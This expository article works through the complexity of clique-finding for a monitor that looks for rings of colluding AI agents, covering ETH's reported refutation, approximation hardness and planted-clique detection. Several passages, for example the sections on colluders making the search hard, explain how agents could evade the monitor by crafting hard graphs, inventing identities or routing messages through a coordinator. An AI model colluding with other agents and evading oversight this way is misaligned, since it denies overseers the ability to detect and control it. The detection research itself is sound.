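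Researchers have also proved some limits without assuming any hypothesis, though only for restricted methods. Atserias studied resolution, a proof method that derives each new clause from two earlier ones. It covers the reasoning of many practical clique-finding programs. For a wide range of clique sizes, he constructed graphs without a clique of size *k* for which any resolution proof of this needs *n*^Ω(*k*) steps, where Ω(*k*) means at least some constant times *k*. Programs that work this way can't avoid the dependence on *k* on those graphs, but a program based on matrix multiplication might.

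A proof of a similar limit for all methods seems far off. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) points out that proving an *n*^Ω(*k*) bound for circuits of any depth, where *k* grows with *n*, would also prove that P ≠ NP.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Until October 2026, most claims about exactly how much time clique requires relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) time in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables.

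Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists two consequences for clique if the exponential time hypothesis were true. First, finding a maximum clique among *n* agents would take 2^Ω(*n*) time, or 2^Ω(√*m*) for a graph with *m* edges. Second, no algorithm could find a clique of size *k* in *f*(*k*) · *n*^(o(*k*)) time, where o(*k*) stands for anything that grows more slowly than *k*, such as √*k*. Checking every set of *k* agents would then be close to the best possible method, apart from a constant factor in the exponent. Chen and colleagues proved the second consequence in 2006.

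Extending Karp's reduction shows the connection. Divide the clauses of a formula into *k* groups. For each group, make one vertex for every way to set its variables that satisfies all its clauses. Join two vertices from different groups if they agree on the variables they share. A clique of size *k* gives a solution to the formula. With *m* clauses, the graph has at most *k* · 7^(*m*/*k*) vertices, because each clause of three literals has at most seven satisfying settings. If an algorithm could find the clique in time *N*^(o(*k*)), where *N* is the number of vertices, it could solve 3SAT in 2^(o(*m*)) time. A known method lets researchers assume that *m* is proportional to the number of variables, so this would contradict ETH.

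On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes ETH, and Anthropic released another soon afterwards. For clauses of any fixed maximum length, they count the solutions of a formula in

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

time, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so the time eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) for every constant *c* above 0. Others soon found simpler proofs, including one that Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described a month later.

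The new algorithms rewrite a count as a sum of terms that a program can evaluate in different orders. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, uses an identity that also appears in Anthropic's paper. In its simplest form, it is

U₁₂V₁₂ + U₂₁V₂₁ = U₁₂V₂₁ + U₂₁V₁₂ + (U₁₂ − U₂₁)(V₁₂ − V₂₁)

For example, if U₁₂ = 5, U₂₁ = 2, V₁₂ = 3 and V₂₁ = 4, both sides equal 23. The right side has more terms, but swapping the indices lets the program group the factors differently. The program chooses the grouping that takes less computation for each term, then repeats the step on smaller pieces. This saves more computation than the extra terms add.

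### Maximum clique in subexponential time

A faster algorithm for 3SAT doesn't automatically speed up other NP-hard problems, because translating a problem into a formula can add so many variables that the advantage disappears. *The Exponential Time Refutation* gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, for which the best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ time. Maximum clique does benefit, because its translation needs only about 3*n* variables.

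The formula has one variable for each agent, which is true if the agent is in the clique. For every two agents A and B that share no edge, it includes the clause (¬A or ¬B), so at most one of them can be in the clique. To require at least *k* true variables, the formula can simulate a circuit that adds up the *n* variables. Each adder turns three bits into two, so about *n* adders reduce the *n* bits to a short binary number. Giving each output its own variable adds about 2*n* variables, and no clause needs more than four literals.

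The new algorithms can therefore decide whether a clique of size *k* exists in 2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)) time. Trying every *k* from 1 to *n* finds the size of the largest clique and adds only a factor of *n*. Maximum clique now has a subexponential exact algorithm, so the 2^Ω(*n*) lower bound is false.

The bound for graphs with *m* edges is also false. A graph with degeneracy *d* has a subgraph in which every agent has at least *d* neighbours, so the graph has at least *d*(*d* + 1)/2 edges. The degeneracy is therefore below √(2*m*). A program can run the new algorithm on each agent's later neighbours in the degeneracy order, which never number more than √(2*m*).

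None of this makes a real monitor faster. Suppose the hidden constant in the exponent is 1, the logarithms are to base 2, and the translation adds no variables. For 1,200 agents the exponent is then about 1,259, so the bound is worse than trying all 2¹²⁰⁰ sets. The exponent falls below *n* only for more than 65,536 agents, and reaches *n*/2 at 2²⁵⁶ agents, a number with 78 digits. The Bron–Kerbosch algorithm's worst-case bound, 3^(*n*/3), is about 2^(0.53*n*) for a graph of any size.

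### Which lower bounds remain

The table shows what has happened to each claim about clique that ETH once supported. In the third row, ε is any positive constant.

| Claim | Status since the refutation |
|---|---|
| No 2^(o(*n*)) algorithm for *n* agents | False |
| No 2^(o(√*m*)) algorithm for *m* edges | False |
| No 2^(O(*n*^(1−ε))) algorithm for *n* agents | Open, but follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
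| No *f*(*k*) · *n*^(o(*k*)) algorithm | Open, but follows from the *k* × *k* Clique Hypothesis |
| No *f*(*k*) · *n*^*c* algorithm, for any constant *c* | Open, and the same as FPT ≠ W[1] |

The Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, is weaker than ETH. Under SH, no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length *L* in 2^(*L*^(1−ε)) time, for any constant ε above 0. An algorithm with an exponent of *L*^0.99 would refute SH, but one with an exponent of *L*/log *L* would not. The new 3SAT algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor far smaller than any fixed power of *L*, so they don't refute SH.

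Brunner and colleagues prove that many lower bounds based on ETH also hold under SH, with a small loss in the exponent. One is the bound for independent set, the problem of finding the largest group of vertices with no edges between them. Swapping edges and non-edges turns this problem into clique, so the same bound applies. In response to a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant", Brunner and colleagues argue that most of the bounds hardly need to change.

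The loss makes no difference to a monitor. Even an algorithm that takes 2^(*n*^0.9) steps, which would refute SH, would need a 178-digit number of steps for 1,200 agents, so whether a monitor can search a graph of this size doesn't depend on ETH or SH.

SH is less useful for rings of fixed size, because it doesn't separate exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor. The *k* × *k* clique problem is to decide whether *k* teams of *k* agents each contain a clique with one agent from every team. Checking all the choices takes *k*^*k* steps, which is 2^(*k* log *k*), or 10 billion for ten teams of ten. Under ETH, no algorithm takes 2^(o(*k* log *k*)) time, whereas SH would permit one that takes 2^(O(*k*)).

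Szeider has therefore proposed treating the old bound as a hypothesis, the *k* × *k* Clique Hypothesis. According to Molter, Szeider proves that this hypothesis implies both the *f*(*k*) · *n*^(o(*k*)) bound and FPT ≠ W[1]. The algorithm by Vassilevska Williams and Zamir doesn't refute the hypothesis because, as Brunner and colleagues point out, it improves only the constant in the exponent. But deriving the bound for one version of clique by assuming it for another gives weaker support than ETH did, since ETH concerned a different problem that researchers had studied for decades.

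The 3SAT algorithms also don't directly give a faster search for small cliques, because describing a clique with few variables requires long clauses. Writing each member's number in binary takes only about *k* log *n* variables for a clique of size *k*, or 6 × 14 = 84 for six agents out of 10,000. But a clause that forbids two agents who share no edge has to include all the bits of both numbers, which makes 28 literals. The clauses get longer as the number of agents grows, while the new algorithms need clauses of a fixed maximum length. Splitting the clauses into shorter ones would add far too many variables. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat* likewise notes that the reductions go only from satisfiability to clique, and that nobody knows how to get an *f*(*k*) · *n*^(o(*k*)) algorithm from the new results.

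FPT ≠ W[1] is also still open. ETH implies it, so refuting ETH removes one argument for the hypothesis but doesn't disprove it. According to Molter, the refutation shows only that FPT equals M[1], a class contained in W[1]. W[1] could still include problems that have no FPT algorithm, and clique could be one of them.

How much confidence these remaining hypotheses deserve is a matter of judgment. Fischer lists several well-known hypotheses about running times that algebraic algorithms refuted within weeks in autumn 2026, so decades of failed attempts to refute a hypothesis are now weaker evidence that it is true. However, the new algorithms for fixed *k* have only reduced the constant that multiplies *k* in the exponent. Removing *k* from the exponent altogether would be a much larger change.

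### Colluders who try to make the search hard

The argument so far that a monitor can ignore the worst case rests on the assumption that nobody is trying to produce it. But if colluding agents knew that the monitor searched for cliques, they might choose their contacts to make the search as slow as possible.

A small ring can raise the degeneracy of the interaction graph only slightly by itself, because its members control their own contacts but not those between honest agents. Suppose the honest agents' graph has degeneracy *d*, and the ring adds *k* agents with any edges they like. In any set that includes an honest agent, some honest agent has at most *d* honest neighbours and at most *k* ring neighbours within the set. In a set made up only of ring members, nobody has more than *k* − 1 neighbours. The degeneracy of the whole graph is therefore at most *d* + *k*.

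For example, if 10,000 agents have a degeneracy of 30, a ring of 20 can raise it to at most 50. The worst-case bound for listing all maximal cliques then rises from about 18 seconds to about 12 hours, though the actual time would probably be much shorter. A ring of 60 could slow the listing more by copying Moon and Moser's worst case, which has 3.5 billion maximal cliques, but the monitor could still catch the ring by merging overlapping cliques.

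The limit fails if the ring can create edges between honest agents. A member could add hundreds of honest agents to several overlapping group chats, which would make the graph much denser if the monitor drew an edge between every two agents in the same chat. The limit also fails if agents can invent identities, as they could on the German wiki. A monitor can largely prevent both by assigning identities itself and drawing edges only for direct messages, but it would then miss rings whose members coordinate only in group chats or through shared pages.

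## Why a nearly largest clique cannot be guaranteed either

A monitor that can't be sure of finding a whole ring might aim to find part of one instead. If investigators had identified 50 members of a ring of 100, they could probably trace the rest from those agents' records. In any graph where a ring of *k* agents forms a clique, an approximation algorithm with factor *r* would return a clique of at least *k*/*r* agents in polynomial time.

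An approximation guarantee covers only the size of the clique. If a graph contains a colluding ring of 40 agents and an honest team of 60, each forming a clique, an algorithm that approximates the largest clique to within a factor of 2 may return 30 members of the team. The guarantee would still be useful, because the monitor could then clear the team, delete its edges and search again.

A program that returns any single agent is within a factor of *n* of the largest clique, since no clique has more than *n* members. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a much better factor on every graph.

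### Why Karp's reduction is not enough

Karp's reduction turns a formula with *m* clauses into a graph that has a clique of *m* vertices exactly when the formula has a solution. But a formula with 100 clauses and no solution may have a setting of its variables that satisfies 99 of them, and its graph then has a clique of 99. An algorithm that only guarantees a clique within a factor of 2 of the largest could return 50 vertices whether or not a solution exists, so it wouldn't help solve 3SAT.

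To prove that approximation is hard, a reduction has to create a gap in clique size. The graph it builds must have a large clique if the formula has a solution, and only much smaller ones if it doesn't.

### From a proof checker to a graph

*Interactive Proofs and the Hardness of Approximating Cliques* (Feige, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1991) gave the first reduction with a large enough gap. It starts from a probabilistically checkable proof, which a program can check by reading only a few bits. The program tosses coins to decide which bits to read, then accepts or rejects. If the formula has a solution, at least one proof makes the program accept on every outcome of the coin tosses. If it has none, the program rejects any attempted proof on at least half of the outcomes.

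The graph has one vertex for each possible accepting run, which is a coin outcome together with bit values that would make the program accept. Two vertices share an edge if their runs agree on every bit they both read.

Suppose a proof has three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the program picks one of three tests at random. Each test has two accepting runs, so the graph has six vertices.

| Test | First accepting run | Second accepting run |
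|---|---|---|
| *a* ≠ *b* | *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | *a* = 1, *b* = 0 |
| *b* ≠ *c* | *b* = 1, *c* = 0 | *b* = 0, *c* = 1 |
| *a* = *c* | *a* = 0, *c* = 0 | *a* = 1, *c* = 1 |

The three runs in the middle column agree with one another, so they form a clique of three, which corresponds to the proof 010. The runs in the last column form another clique of three, for the proof 101. If the third test is instead *a* ≠ *c*, every proof fails at least one test, because three bits can't all differ from each other. The six vertices then form a single loop, and the largest clique has two vertices.

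In general, the size of the largest clique equals the number of coin outcomes for which the program accepts the best proof. All the runs that accept a given proof agree with each other, so they form a clique. Conversely, the bits read by the runs in a clique never conflict, so they fit together into one proof that all those runs accept. A clique can't contain two runs with the same coin outcome, because they would disagree on some bit.

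A formula with a solution therefore gives a graph whose largest clique is at least twice the size of the largest clique from a formula without a solution. An algorithm with an approximation factor below 2 could distinguish the two cases.

### A proof in which errors show up everywhere

A plain list of variable settings would not work as the proof, because if it violates one clause out of 100, a program that checks one random clause misses the error 99% of the time.

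Feige and colleagues instead encode the settings as a function that is linear in each of its inputs, over a finite number system. With ten inputs and 1,009 numbers, the function can encode 1,024 settings, and any two different functions of this kind differ at 99% or more of their points. Changing one setting therefore changes the proof almost everywhere. The program samples a few points to test whether the proof is close to such a function. It also adds up the checks for all the clauses with random weights, so a single violated clause almost always makes the total nonzero.

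This program needs on the order of log *n* · log log *n* coin tosses and answer bits. The graph then has *n*^(O(log log *n*)) vertices, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial. Feige and colleagues could therefore prove only that a polynomial-time algorithm with a constant factor would solve every NP problem in *n*^(O(log log *n*)) time. Arora and Safra soon proved that such an algorithm would imply P = NP. Arora, Lund and colleagues then cut the number of answer bits to a constant, a result called the PCP theorem.

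### From a factor of 2 to a factor of almost *n*

The gap widens if the program runs several times, with new coin flips each time, and accepts only if every run accepts. After ℓ runs, it accepts a false proof for at most 1 in 2^ℓ of the possible coin-flip sequences.

Taking a product does the same thing directly to a graph. Each new vertex is a list of ℓ old vertices, and two lists share an edge if the vertices in each position are the same or neighbours. A largest clique of ω vertices becomes one of ω^ℓ. For the two small graphs above, ℓ = 10 turns largest cliques of three and two vertices into cliques of 59,049 and 1,024, so the ratio rises from 1.5 to about 58. But the number of vertices in each graph rises from six to about 60 million.

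A graph with *N* vertices grows to *N*^ℓ vertices, which stays polynomial only if ℓ is fixed. Plain repetition can therefore rule out any constant factor, but not a factor such as √*n*. Ruling out larger factors took two improvements.

The first reduces the number of vertices for each coin outcome. In the small example, the program reads two bits, but once it has read *a*, only one value of *b* passes the test, so each test has one free bit and two accepting runs. In 1999, Johan Håstad published a proof checker that accepts a false proof with probability at most 2^(−ℓ) and uses only *c*ℓ free bits, where *c* can be as close to 0 as desired.

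The second improvement reuses coin tosses. A function called a disperser turns one string of *R* coin tosses into many shorter strings, each long enough for one run of the program. Any *K* of the long strings together produce at least a chosen fraction of all the short ones. If the program accepts a false proof on less than that fraction of the short strings, fewer than *K* long strings can make it accept in every run.

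Håstad's reduction chose its repetitions at random, so it needed the assumption that NP ≠ ZPP, where ZPP contains the problems that a randomised algorithm can solve without error in polynomial time on average. Assuming only P ≠ NP, Håstad ruled out factors of *n*^(1/2−ε). *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number* (Zuckerman, 2007) removed the randomness by constructing good enough dispersers. The final graph has 2^((1+δ)*R*) vertices, where δ can be as small as desired. Its largest clique has 2^*R* vertices if the formula has a solution, and at most 2^(δ*R*) if it doesn't. Approximating the largest clique within a factor of *n*^(1−ε) is therefore NP-hard for every ε above 0.

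This theorem relies only on P ≠ NP, so the refutation of ETH doesn't affect it. It also never needed the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), the conjecture says roughly that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable. Aaronson describes its main use as being for problems where semidefinite programming, a standard method, already gives a decent approximation, and the conjecture implies that even a slight improvement is NP-hard. For clique, Zuckerman's theorem had already shown that approximation is NP-hard for factors almost up to the trivial factor of *n*.

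### What the theorem means for 10,000 agents

For *n* = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the factor *n*^(1−ε) is about 3,981. To achieve it, an algorithm only has to distinguish a clique of thousands of agents from one of a few, which is easy for 10,000 agents. A program can check every set of three agents and return any clique it finds. Since no clique has more than 10,000 members, the largest is at most 10,000/3, or about 3,333, times the size of the one returned.

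This does not contradict the theorem, which is asymptotic and rules out only algorithms that achieve the factor for every *n*. When *n* is small, the smaller of the two cliques is so tiny that a quick search can tell the cases apart. The table uses the clique sizes from Zuckerman's proof, with δ chosen to give a factor of *n*^0.9.

| Agents (*n*) | Factor | Largest clique if a solution exists | Largest clique if not, at most |
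|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,981 | 6,310 | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 251,000 | 501,000 | 2 |
| 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁶ | 10³⁸ | 100 |

In the first row, the graph in the second case has no edges. Even with 10²⁰ agents, the program would only have to look for cliques of 11 agents to tell the cases apart, although checking every set of that size would be infeasible.

An algorithm that Uriel Feige published in 2004 has the best known guarantee for all graphs. The largest clique can be bigger than the one it returns by a factor of at most the order of *n*(log log *n*)²/(log *n*)³. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, this factor is 59 for 10,000 agents, and it stays below *n*^0.9 until *n* reaches about 10⁴⁹. If the largest clique contained 750 of the 10,000 agents, the algorithm would guarantee a clique of only about 13, which might not be part of the larger one.

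A cruder method gives a guarantee without any hidden constants. The monitor divides the 10,000 agents into 167 groups of at most 60 and runs the Bron–Kerbosch algorithm on each group. In the worst case this takes about ten minutes at a billion steps per second. A ring of 1,000 must have at least six members in some group, so the monitor always finds a clique of at least six. Groups of 90 would raise the guarantee to only nine agents, but would raise the worst-case time to about nine months.

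For a ring of 20, both methods guarantee only that some group contains at least one member of the ring. This isn't useful, because it is true of any ring, however the agents are divided.

### Approximation when the ring is small

Zuckerman's theorem is about graphs in which the clique may contain a large share of the vertices. A monitor looking for 20 colluders among 10,000 agents has a different problem, and a fixed-parameter algorithm might still help. Such an algorithm would run in *f*(*k*) · *n*^*c* time and return a clique of at least *k*/*r* agents whenever a clique of *k* exists.

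Exhaustive search gives only a weak guarantee of this kind. Checking all sets of four agents takes about five days at a billion sets per second, and if there is a ring of 20, it guarantees only a clique of four, which is smaller by a factor of 5. Checking all sets of five takes 26 years. A clique of four would also be weak evidence of collusion, because four honest agents can easily be in contact with one another.

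Repetition doesn't help prove hardness here. Exact search distinguishes a clique of 20 from one of 19, a ratio of only 1.05. Raising that ratio to 2 takes 14 repetitions, which would turn a graph of 10,000 agents into one with 10⁵⁶ vertices. For a clique of size *k*, it takes about 0.7*k* repetitions, so a graph of *n* agents would grow to about *n*<sup>0.7*k*</sup> vertices, with *k* back in the exponent.

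Bingkai Lin found a way around this in 2021 and proved that no fixed-parameter algorithm achieves any constant factor unless FPT = W[1]. In 2022 Karthik and Khot extended this result to some factors that grow with *k*, though more slowly than any fixed power of *k*, even *k*^0.01.

An earlier result was stronger but relied on a stronger hypothesis. In 2017 Chalermsook and colleagues ruled out every approximation factor that grows more slowly than *k*, so a fixed-parameter algorithm could guarantee no more than some constant number of agents, however large the ring. They assumed Gap-ETH, which says that even distinguishing formulas that have a solution from those in which every setting violates some fixed share of the clauses takes exponential time. Any algorithm that solves 3SAT can make this distinction, so Gap-ETH implies ETH, and both turned out to be false. *Improved Hardness of Approximating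 k-Clique under ETH* (2023) bases its main results on ETH, so they have lost their support too.

The conclusions of these papers could still be true. The theorems by Lin and by Karthik and Khot are unaffected, because they need only FPT ≠ W[1], a hypothesis that researchers still use. Two weeks after the refutation of ETH, Siam (2026) proved in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* that a problem about finding a few variables whose settings always simplify a formula is W[1]-hard. Siam also showed that a much faster algorithm for a related problem would yield a 3SAT algorithm better than the new ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers can use such comparisons to judge, without assuming ETH, how hard an improvement would be.

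### Whether a monitor would ever meet such graphs

The graphs in these proofs are built by comparing the runs of a proof checker. Agents don't choose their contacts that way, so such graphs may never arise in practice. The running times reported earlier support this, since programs found an exact maximum clique within a minute on nearly all the large graphs. The exceptions are hard to recognise by eye. *A short review on the maximum clique problem algorithms* (2024) points out that a graph's density is only sometimes a sign of difficulty.

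Hardness of approximation rules out a good guarantee for all graphs in advance, but after a search, a monitor can still bound how far its answer falls short of the largest clique in that graph. If the graph's degeneracy is 30, its largest clique has at most 31 members. If the program has found a clique of 20 when its time runs out, the largest clique is at most 1.55 times that size.

This isn't enough for someone who must decide beforehand whether to rely on the monitor, because the agents it watches help shape the graph. Colluding agents could take a hard formula whose solution they know, build the corresponding graph, and contact one another in the pattern of its edges. The monitor would then have to search for a clique whose location the agents already knew.

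P ≠ NP alone doesn't imply that they could do this, because hard formulas might exist without anyone being able to produce one together with its solution. Cryptography relies on the stronger assumption that people can produce hard problems with known answers, so a monitor would be unwise to assume it is false.

The colluders would also need large numbers, because a small ring can hardly raise the degeneracy of the graph. Several hundred agents would be a more serious problem. Three algorithms failed within four hours to solve the artificial benchmark graph, which has only 800 vertices, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But each agent would have to contact a specific set of several hundred others and avoid the rest, under the monitor's own rule for edges.

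Agents capable of this can escape detection much more easily by passing their messages through a coordinator. The ring then never forms a clique, so even a perfect clique-finding algorithm would miss it.

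## Cliques that arise by chance and cliques hidden in noise

The graphs in these hardness proofs are specially constructed, and colluding agents would struggle to imitate them. Noise is a more common obstacle, because honest agents sometimes interact or behave alike by chance, and some of the resulting edges form cliques. A colluding ring stands out only if it is larger than the cliques that chance produces, and even then the monitor needs a way to find it in a reasonable time.

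### How many cliques arise by chance

In the simplest model of noise, the Erdős–Rényi random graph, every two of the *n* agents share an edge with the same probability *p*, independently of all other pairs. A set of *k* agents contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that it forms a clique is *p* raised to that power. There are C(*n*, *k*) such sets. Expected values add up even when the sets overlap, so the expected number of cliques of size *k* is

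C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^(*k*(*k* − 1)/2)

Suppose there are 10,000 agents and *p* is 0.01, so that each agent has about 100 chance neighbours. There are about 4.16 × 10¹⁴ sets of four agents, and each is a clique with probability 0.01⁶ = 10⁻¹², which gives an expected 416 cliques of four. The expected number is 0.008 for cliques of five and about one in 700 million for cliques of six. The probability that at least one clique of a given size exists is no higher than the expected number of that size, so a ring of six is easy to distinguish from chance.

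The expected number falls this fast because each additional agent must have an edge to every agent already in the clique. The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 agents and other values of *p*.

| Probability of a chance edge (*p*) | Chance neighbours per agent | Largest clique size expected at least once | Expected cliques of that size | Expected cliques with one more agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
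| 0.001 | 10 | 3 | 167 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4 | 416 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 7 | 1,980 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 21 | 12 | 0.003 |

Among 10,000 agents, when half of all pairs share an edge by chance, a colluding ring of 20 is one of about 26,000 cliques of its size. The size of the largest chance cliques depends much more on the density of the graph than on the number of agents. If each pair shares an edge with probability *p* = 0.01, the largest chance cliques would have four members among 10,000 agents and six among a million.

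The same formula applies to the false edges that come from testing many pairs. In the earlier example of 1,000 unrelated agents and an error rate of 1%, testing would produce an average of 166 false triangles but only 0.04 false cliques of four, so a ring of ten would be easy to recognise.

### Why real graphs contain more cliques

Real interaction graphs have teams and hubs, and both create larger cliques than this model predicts. Suppose the 10,000 agents work in 100 teams of 100, the overall density is still 0.01, and about half of all edges are inside teams. Two members of the same team then share an edge with probability about 1/2, and the teams contain about 3.6 million chance cliques of six agents and about 49 of ten. A monitor that used the simple model would treat each of these cliques as nearly impossible to get by chance.

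Hubs have a similar effect. In a common model, two agents with *a* and *b* neighbours share an edge with probability of about *ab*/(2*m*), where *m* is the number of edges in the graph. In a graph with 500,000 edges, two agents with 700 neighbours each would share an edge with probability 0.49. A hundred such hubs would, by chance, form cliques about as large as those in one of the teams.

A better null model randomises the contacts but keeps each agent's number of neighbours. The program repeatedly picks two edges at random, say AB and CD, and replaces them with AD and CB unless one of those already exists. To preserve the team structure too, it swaps only when A and C share a team and B and D share a team. After many swaps, it finds the largest clique in the shuffled graph. It repeats this to see how often chance produces a clique as large as the real one, as in the earlier permutation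 tests. If the edges come from shared pages, the monitor should shuffle the visits instead, because projection turns all the visitors to a page into a clique.

The list of teams should come from the agents' assignments, not from clusters in the graph. A clustering method might label a ring of 30 colluding agents as a team. Swaps within that team couldn't change anything, because every pair in it already shares an edge. Every shuffled graph would therefore contain the ring, and it would look normal.

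### The planted clique problem

An exhaustive search can find a ring that is larger than any chance clique, but the search may take too long. Computer scientists study this difficulty through the planted clique problem. A program receives a graph in which every two agents share an edge with probability 1/2. Someone may also have picked *k* agents at random and added every missing edge between them. In the detection version, the program has to determine whether this happened. In the recovery version, it has to identify the *k* agents.

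What is possible depends on the size of the planted clique:

| Size of the clique (*k*) | What can find it | For *n* = 10,000 | For *n* = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 · log₂ *n* | No method | Below 27 | Below 80 |
| Between that and √*n* | Exhaustive search, but no known polynomial-time method | 27 to 100 | 80 to 1 million |
| At least a constant times √*n* | Polynomial-time methods | From about 100 | From about 1 million |

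No method can identify the smallest planted cliques because the graph contains so many others of the same size. A planted clique of 15 among 10,000 agents is one of about 19 million billion cliques of its size, and nothing in the graph distinguishes it from the rest.

For cliques of intermediate size, a program can check every set of slightly more than 2 · log₂ *n* agents, since a random graph almost never contains a clique that large. This takes *n*^(O(log *n*)) steps, which is called quasi-polynomial time. The exponent grows very slowly with *n*.

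The planted clique conjecture is that no much faster algorithm exists. *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements* (Havlicek, Docter and Khot, 2026) states it for *k* = *n*^(1/2−ε), where ε is fixed between 0 and 1/2. In this version, every polynomial-time algorithm's advantage over guessing at detection shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

### Counting edges and neighbours

The crudest test counts all the edges. A random graph of 10,000 agents has about 25 million, with a standard deviation of about 3,500. Planting a clique of 100 adds about 2,500 edges, so a program that uses the total to guess whether a clique was planted is right about 64% of the time. Havlicek and colleagues note that edge counting keeps some constant advantage over random guessing whenever the clique size *k* is a constant times √*n*. But someone monitoring real agents doesn't know the edge probability *p*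 exactly. If *p* were 0.5001 instead of 0.5, the graph would have about 5,000 extra edges, twice as many as the clique adds.

Counting each agent's neighbours is more useful. An honest agent has about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, and belonging to a ring of *k* agents adds about *k*/2. Each member of a ring of 100 has about 50 extra neighbours, well within the normal variation. The ring needs roughly 700 members before every one of them has more neighbours than every honest agent. Luděk Kučera observed in 1995 that this test works in general when *k* is at least a constant times √(*n* log *n*).

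### The spectral method

A spectral method uses the connections among an agent's neighbours, which the number of neighbours doesn't show. It starts by giving every agent a random score. In each round, it replaces each agent's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores minus the sum of everyone else's. The scores of ring members keep reinforcing one another, while the contributions of honest agents mostly cancel out. If the ring is large enough, its members end up with the largest scores in absolute value, all with the same sign.

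The final scores are an eigenvector of a matrix that has +1 for each pair of agents with an edge and −1 for each pair without one. The eigenvalue is the factor by which the scores grow in each round. For a random graph, the largest eigenvalue is about 2√*n*, or 200 for 10,000 agents. A ring of *k* agents raises it to about *k* + *n*/*k* if *k* exceeds √*n*, which gives 217 for a ring of 150 and 250 for a ring of 200. A ring of fewer than 100 has no visible effect on it.

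In 1998 Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov, in *Finding a large hidden clique in a random graph*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a proof. They used the ordinary adjacency matrix, whose first eigenvector mostly reflects the overall density of the graph, so they looked at the second. The algorithm has two steps:

1. It selects the *k* agents with the largest entries in the second eigenvector, ignoring signs. Most of them are in the ring, but a few may be honest.
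2. It returns all agents that are neighbours of at least three quarters of the selected agents. Ring members are neighbours of nearly all of them, and honest agents of only about half.

The proof covers rings of at least 10√*n* agents. For smaller rings, Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov add a step that picks a few "seed" agents and keeps only the agents that neighbour every seed. If the seeds are all in the ring, every other ring member remains, but each seed removes about half of the remaining honest agents. With two seeds from a ring of 100 in a population of 10,000, about 2,500 of the 9,900 honest agents remain. The ring's size goes from the square root of the population to almost twice the square root of the number of agents left.

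The program doesn't know who is in the ring, so it has to try many seed sets. Trying all sets of *s* seeds multiplies the running time by up to *n*^*s*. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, point out that random sets are enough. The probability that two random agents both belong to a ring of 100 is about 1 in 10,000, so the program needs tens of thousands of random pairs instead of all 50 million. With more seeds, the method can find a ring whose size is any constant times √*n*, however small the constant, but each halving of the constant multiplies the running time by about *n*.

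### Counting patterns with signs

Kunisky and Mao reduce this computation with a different method that counts small patterns of edges. Again, a pair of agents counts as +1 if it has an edge and −1 if it doesn't. For a pattern such as a triangle, the program multiplies the three numbers for every set of three agents and adds up the products. In a random graph, each product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the total is close to zero, but three ring members always contribute +1.

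A single pattern gives only a weak signal. A ring of 100 among 10,000 agents contains 161,700 triangles, but the standard deviation of the triangle total is about 408,000, so the ring shifts the total by only 0.4 standard deviations. Adding up many patterns gives a stronger signal because their random errors are uncorrelated and partly cancel out. For example, ten labelled agents can be connected in a tree (a connected graph without loops) in 100 million ways. If the program adds up the totals for all these trees, the same ring shifts the sum by 3.3 standard deviations.

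The general threshold follows from the number of patterns. Suppose the ring has λ√*n* members and there are about *c*^*v* · *v*! patterns on *v* labelled agents. The ring contains about *k*^*v*/*v*! sets of *v* agents and the whole graph about *n*^*v*/*v*!. Each set contributes one term per pattern, and the standard deviation is the square root of the number of terms. The shift, in standard deviations, is therefore about

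(*k*^*v*/*v*!) · (*c*^*v* · *v*!) / √((*n*^*v*/*v*!) · (*c*^*v* · *v*!)) = (λ√*c*)^*v*

This grows with *v* if λ is greater than 1/√*c*, so a richer family of patterns can reveal smaller rings. For trees, *c* = *e* ≈ 2.718, so the threshold is about 0.607√*n*. Deshpande and Montanari had already reached this threshold with a message-passing algorithm, which keeps updating each agent's score, an estimate of how likely that agent is to be in the ring.

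A program can't add up complicated patterns quickly, so Kunisky and Mao use patterns of treewidth at most 2, which may contain loops but are still structured much like trees. For these patterns *c* is about 9.073, and the threshold falls to 0.3320√*n*. To count them, the program colours the agents at random and uses only the placements in which every agent has a different colour. It can then build up the count from smaller pieces, because it only has to keep track of which colours each piece has used. Much of the work is matrix multiplication, so the running time is about *n*^ω, where ω is the exponent for multiplying matrices.

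They also combine tree counts with seed sets, using fast matrix multiplication to process many seed sets together. The table compares their best running times for randomized algorithms with the best that followed from earlier work.

| Smallest clique, as a multiple of √*n* | Agents, if *n* = 10,000 | Earlier running time | Kunisky and Mao |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6066 | 61 | *n*^2 | *n*^2 |
| 0.4289 | 43 | *n*^2.5 | *n*^2.0428 |
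| 0.3320 | 33 | *n*^3 | *n*^2.3712 |
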